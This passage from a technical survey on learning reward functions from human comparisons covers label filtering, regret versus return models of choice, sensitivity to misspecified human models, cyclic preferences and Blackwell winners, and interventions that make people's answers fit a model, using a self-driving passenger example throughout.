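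The evidence that filtering does harm is weaker for real choices. Yuan and colleagues adapted RIME to a fixed set of crowd labels and found that it scored slightly below an unfiltered model on three of five robot-arm tasks. They suspect that it removed truly ambiguous comparisons, but the gaps were only two to three percentage points and within the variation between runs. They also say that filtering lowered performance on most of the three tasks with expert data, but their results show small gains on two of them and a large gain on the third.

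Real people disagree on about 25% of comparisons, according to studies cited in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025). A developer who uses that figure as an error rate will treat every minority view as noise. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generation, deliberately does something similar. It counts noisy labels among minority preferences and adjusts for both in favour of the general public. Deciding whose preferences count should not be a side effect of data cleaning.

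Filtering each person's answers separately would avoid comparing them with the majority's, but it would need enough answers from each person. When questions state the weights, as in Pb-MORL, the filter can compare each answer with the prediction for those weights. *Preference VLM* (2025) applies thresholds like RIME's to labels from a vision-language model, but sends the most suspect comparisons to people instead of discarding them. For a reward vector, people could also say which option is better on each objective. If the safety-minded passenger agrees that the first option is 20 points faster and 6 points less safe and still picks the second, her answer is not a mistake.

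## When the assumed model of choice is wrong

In the experiments above, choosers followed the assumed rule except for accidental errors. People may also reliably follow a different rule. A filter then removes little, and more answers only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Most methods assume that people compare the rewards collected within two clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Without randomness in the environment, it is

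regret = V(start) − [G + V(end)]

Here G is the utility collected within the clip, and V is the maximum utility still obtainable from the state where the clip starts or ends. Perfect driving has a regret of zero. The chance of choosing a clip is the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus this clip's regret.

Suppose a passenger with weights of (0.3, 0.7) and a precision of 1 sees only the first half of each manoeuvre. In one clip the car pulls out to overtake the lorry (A), and in the other it stays behind (B).

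| Clip | Return within the clip | Best return afterwards | Utility within the clip | Utility of the whole trajectory | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Staying behind | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 0.85 | 2.4 | 0 |

She picks the first clip 61% of the time if she judges by return, but 38% of the time if she judges by regret, because she can see where the manoeuvre is heading. In the second case, the first clip loses most of its comparisons even though it is faster and equally safe. If an algorithm assumes she judges by return, no permitted weights can explain that result at any precision, and the closest fit is that she doesn't care about speed.

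Showing whole trajectories would solve this. If there is no randomness, the two models give identical predictions for clips that start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

When outcomes are partly random, regret does not depend on luck. Someone who judges by regret marks down a driver who overtakes on a blind bend, even if no crash follows. Their answers are therefore informative about risk even when they make no errors. Suppose a gamble has even odds of losing 10 points or winning a prize, and refusing it earns nothing. Someone who judges by return without error ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, so this ranking does not show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret without error prefers the gamble only when the prize exceeds 10. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons by regret always determine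 which policies are best, whereas comparisons by return sometimes do not.

To find out which rule people follow, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Each move cost one or two dollars, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. The workers had learned these values, so the researchers knew which reward the workers were supposed to apply. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

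The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the recorded answer. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because an answer of "no preference" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

The regret model led to near-optimal deliveries more often than the return model with 18 to 90 answers, and both always did with 180 or more. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the return model, which did worse than random moves without that data.

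### An advantage mistaken for a reward

An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return after the best action in the same state. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. A clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages, with the sign reversed. In the example, pulling out has an advantage of −0.5 and staying behind has an advantage of zero.

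If people choose by regret but the algorithm models them as choosing by return, it learns their advantage function and uses it as a reward function. Knox and colleagues find that this does surprisingly little harm. With an exact advantage function, the same policies remain best, and the agent learns faster because a bad decision lowers its reward immediately. They suggest that this may be why methods based on return work so well in practice. Interpreting the learned function as an advantage also gives a reason for scoring each of a chatbot's replies in isolation, since an advantage already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

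Small errors in the learned values cause the problem. The best action in every state should score exactly zero, but choices between clips of equal length do not show whether a constant has been added to every score. A car that can get a positive total by driving round a loop will never finish the trip. If every loop has a negative total, the car will end the trip even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the total for the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding steps from after the end of the task, which always earn zero, brought the learned values closer to zero but did not fully remove the bias.

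A reward vector has a further problem when each question includes the weights, as in Pb-MORL. Suppose a clip ends just before the car must either overtake or stay behind, and the chooser compares it with one that ends with the car parked. If she judges by regret, she includes the value of the best continuation when she judges the first clip. The best continuation is overtaking, worth 4, when only speed counts, and staying behind, worth 3, when only safety counts. A vector fitted to these answers values the rest of the trip at (4, 3), although no trajectory is both that fast and that safe. At weights of (0.4, 0.6), it predicts a utility of 3.4, but both options are worth 2.2. The best continuation changes with the weights, so no fixed vector can fit her answers under all of them.

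### How accurate the model has to be

Regret is only one alternative to the usual model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how much error in any model of human behaviour an algorithm can tolerate. They study learning from demonstrations, and their first theorem covers continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the algorithm assumes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

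The construction makes the demonstrator far more likely to choose exactly the recorded steering angles if she has a particular reward. Those angles make up so little of the range that her overall behaviour barely changes, but the algorithm infers the wrong reward from them. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

Comparisons have only two possible answers, which leaves little room for this trick, but they can be fragile in another way. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a passenger will pick the better of two very unequal options 99.9% of the time, but occasional slips lower this to 99%. The inferred difference in utility then falls from 6.9 to 4.6. If the passenger picked the better option 62% of the time, the same 0.9-percentage-point shift would change the inferred difference by only about 0.04.

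The second theorem is more encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The divergence is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c is the smallest curvature of the log-probability of an action as the reward changes. Roughly, the condition rules out a demonstrator whose probability of taking an action falls and then rises again as some reward increases. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

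When the objectives are known and the algorithm learns only the trade-off weights, c plays the same role as the curvature γ in the earlier sample-size bounds. If the algorithm must learn both the objectives and the weights from one person's choices, the matrix ambiguity makes c zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

The bounds can also be very loose. For a demonstrator who discounts the future too heavily, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in the discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most one, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound is 360. For comparison, a demonstrator who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 0.69 from a coin toss.

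Reward inference worked better in their experiments than the bounds suggest. In small grids, simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, ten people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed behaviour approached the real behaviour. Only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, was inferred in each experiment, so the results don't show how errors spread across several objectives.

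*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurts inference much more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a distant one. An algorithm that assumes she considered both infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

### Which mistakes are harmless

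In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which wrong assumptions still lead to a usable reward, given unlimited data. They study demonstrations, but one of their models applies directly to some comparisons. It assumes people take each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return after that action). When there are only two actions to choose from in the same state, this is the regret model.

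| What the algorithm gets wrong | Are the best policies still right? | Is the ranking of all policies still right? |
|---|---|---|
| The precision β | Yes | Yes |
| The form of the noise, if the best actions are still the most likely | Yes | Not in general |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How the environment responds to actions | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no errors. The maximum-entropy model, which MORAL uses, preserves the ranking of policies only when the error is in the assumed amount of randomness.

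These guarantees are weaker for a reward vector. A wrong precision is harmless when it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. If the algorithm learns each component separately, as MORAL does, each can be scaled by a different constant, which changes the trade-off between them. If the objectives are known and the weights must sum to one, the weights cannot all scale by the same constant, so their ratios change instead. In the earlier example, assuming a precision of 1 for a passenger whose precision was 5 reduced her inferred speed weight from 0.3 to 0.

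The second row of the table can mislead in a similar way. Suppose someone answers separate questions about speed and safety, and picks the better option 60% of the time, however large the difference. The learned difference between A and B is (0.41, −0.41) instead of (3, −2). A still correctly scores higher on speed and B on safety, but the best choice now switches at a speed weight of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

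A wrong discount factor tilts the weights when the objectives pay off at different times, as in the earlier example of short-sightedness.

These theorems concern whether the result is exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong it is and conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for measuring the distance between rewards by their parameters. Two rewards can have very different parameters but rank all policies identically, or have similar parameters but rank them in opposite orders.

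Their own measure compares the rankings and ignores the size of the reward, which partly explains the pessimistic conclusion. A passenger with a precision of 0.1 who prefers B to A by 0.5 picks B 51% of the time. A slight habit of picking whichever clip appears on the left could reverse that majority if A is usually on the left. The reversal does her little harm if her preference is weak, but serious harm if she cares a great deal and merely chooses carelessly. Her answers to this question alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

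### Preferences that go in circles

All the models so far assign each option a utility, though they differ in how utility determines choice. Some reasonable choice rules don't fit any assignment of utilities. Suppose a passenger compares routes two at a time and always picks the one that is better on more objectives. For speed, safety and comfort, where higher is better, the tunnel scores (3, 2, 1), the bridge (1, 3, 2) and the ring road (2, 1, 3). The passenger picks the bridge over the tunnel, the ring road over the bridge, and the tunnel over the ring road, so no utilities can match all three choices.

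She prefers the bridge to the tunnel because it is safer and more comfortable. She prefers the ring road to the bridge because it is faster and more comfortable. But she prefers the tunnel to the ring road because it is faster and safer. No weighted sum can reproduce this cycle, because each route would need a higher utility than itself.

If the three comparisons are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three routes have the same utility, which happens only with equal weights. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, so it can't distinguish a passenger who always answers the same question the same way from one who answers at random. Asking each question twice would reveal the difference.

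An algorithm can't detect the cycle if one comparison is missing. The answers about the bridge are consistent with ranking the ring road first, the bridge second and the tunnel third, so an algorithm that never asks for a comparison between the tunnel and the ring road will recommend the ring road. If a different comparison were missing, it would recommend a different route.

Game theory offers a way to choose without utilities. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time against any other option or lottery. Such a lottery always exists, and for the three routes it picks each one a third of the time.

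In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) argue that a single overall comparison is not enough to find a good lottery. In their example, 60% of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one, so the comfortable policy is the von Neumann winner. Yet most people prefer an even mixture of the two to either one, because the mixture does acceptably well on both comfort and speed.

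The Blackwell winner method asks people to compare policies on each criterion separately and records how often each policy wins. Somebody must also specify a target set of acceptable combinations of winning rates. The Blackwell winner is the lottery over policies whose winning rates stay closest to that set against the toughest opponent.

Suppose 90% of passengers judge A faster than B, and 10% judge A safer. The target is a win rate of at least 40% on each objective, and a policy compared with itself counts as winning half the time.

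| Policy | Worst winning rate on speed | Worst winning rate on safety | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 10% | 30 points |
| Always B | 10% | 50% | 30 points |
| A or B with equal chance | 30% | 30% | 10 points |

The even mixture is the Blackwell winner, but no weighted average of the winning rates can single it out, because every lottery ties at equal weights and either A or B wins outright at any other weights. Bhatia and colleagues prove that their method can reproduce the result of any weighted average, but that weighted averages cannot reproduce every result of their method.

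In a study where people compared self-driving policies on criteria such as safety and aggressiveness, the Blackwell winner beat the von Neumann winner on people's overall preferences. This supports asking about each criterion separately, even when the goal is one overall decision.

However, the method does not recover a reward vector. Winning rates measure how often one policy beats another, not by how much, so a tiny improvement in safety that everyone notices counts for more than a large one that some people miss. The method also chooses among a fixed list of policies. Bhatia and colleagues do not require the overall preference to be a weighted sum, but someone still has to set the trade-off through the target set instead of through weights, for example by deciding that 40% is enough.

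### Fitting the model to the chooser

The assumption about precision is the easiest to correct. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* fitted a scale for each model before comparing their predictions, which amounts to estimating one precision for all the workers. Shao and colleagues do not require the weights to have a fixed total, so a more discerning user has larger weights, which doesn't change her best policy.

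According to Skalse and Abate's results, though, a wrong assumption about precision does the least harm, at least for a single-number reward. Estimating precision cannot correct a mistaken choice rule. In the example of the half-finished overtaking manoeuvre, no level of precision would have made the return model fit.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the choice rule along with the reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe earlier work on this. One study found that learning people's biases separately from their rewards was difficult in practice. Another proved that if an algorithm learns both from the same data and favours the simplest joint explanation, degenerate solutions are always possible, such as one in which a person has no biases and wants exactly what she chose.

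Researchers can instead write better models of how people choose by hand. Some have modelled people who dislike risk, or who discount the future hyperbolically, so that the same delay matters more when it is sooner. Such models reduce the error, but Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will remove it completely.

### Fitting the chooser to the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try the opposite approach and change how people answer. They used the delivery game and again taught everyone the reward values, so they could check whether people's answers moved towards a given model. They tried three interventions:

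- **Showing the score.** People saw each clip's return or regret while choosing. This works only when the reward is already known, so it serves as a test of whether people can be influenced at all.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate return or regret and practised with feedback. In one version, they then answered questions about a different game.
- **Rewording the question.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judging by return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage judging by regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

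| Intervention | Intended rule | People who received it | Did answers move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
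| Rewording | Return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Training people to judge by return made their answers fit the return model better, but the reward learned from those answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the return model's identifiability problems. The choice of rule therefore matters as well as how closely people follow it, since answers that fit the assumed rule better can still be less useful for learning the reward.

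Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to the new game. These participants reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on return, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people already fitted the regret model better than people trained on return fitted the return model. This suggests that it may often be easier to change the algorithm to assume regret than to train people to match the algorithm's model.

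A further test added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. Asking people which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. Asking which path they would prefer to start with was meant to make them judge paths by their outcome, including luck, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret, which excludes luck. The wording evidently matters, but its effect is hard to predict.

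Most groups were small, and the significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation. With ten people giving 50 answers each, a few unusual participants could account for much of an effect. The results for learned rewards come from comparing performance curves by eye.

Participants also learned fixed dollar values for every coin, roadblock and sheep, so they did not have to weigh objectives themselves. Whether an intervention would change people's own trade-offs remains to be tested. For example, a question about decision-making might draw attention to safety and skew the weights, as uneven attention does.

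For a reward vector, rewording could be most useful in questions about one objective at a time. In the half-finished manoeuvre, the two clips tie if people are asked which has been safer so far, but staying behind should win if they are asked which shows safer driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of answer, because each contains information the other lacks. Judging by return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could use both if it records which question each person answered.
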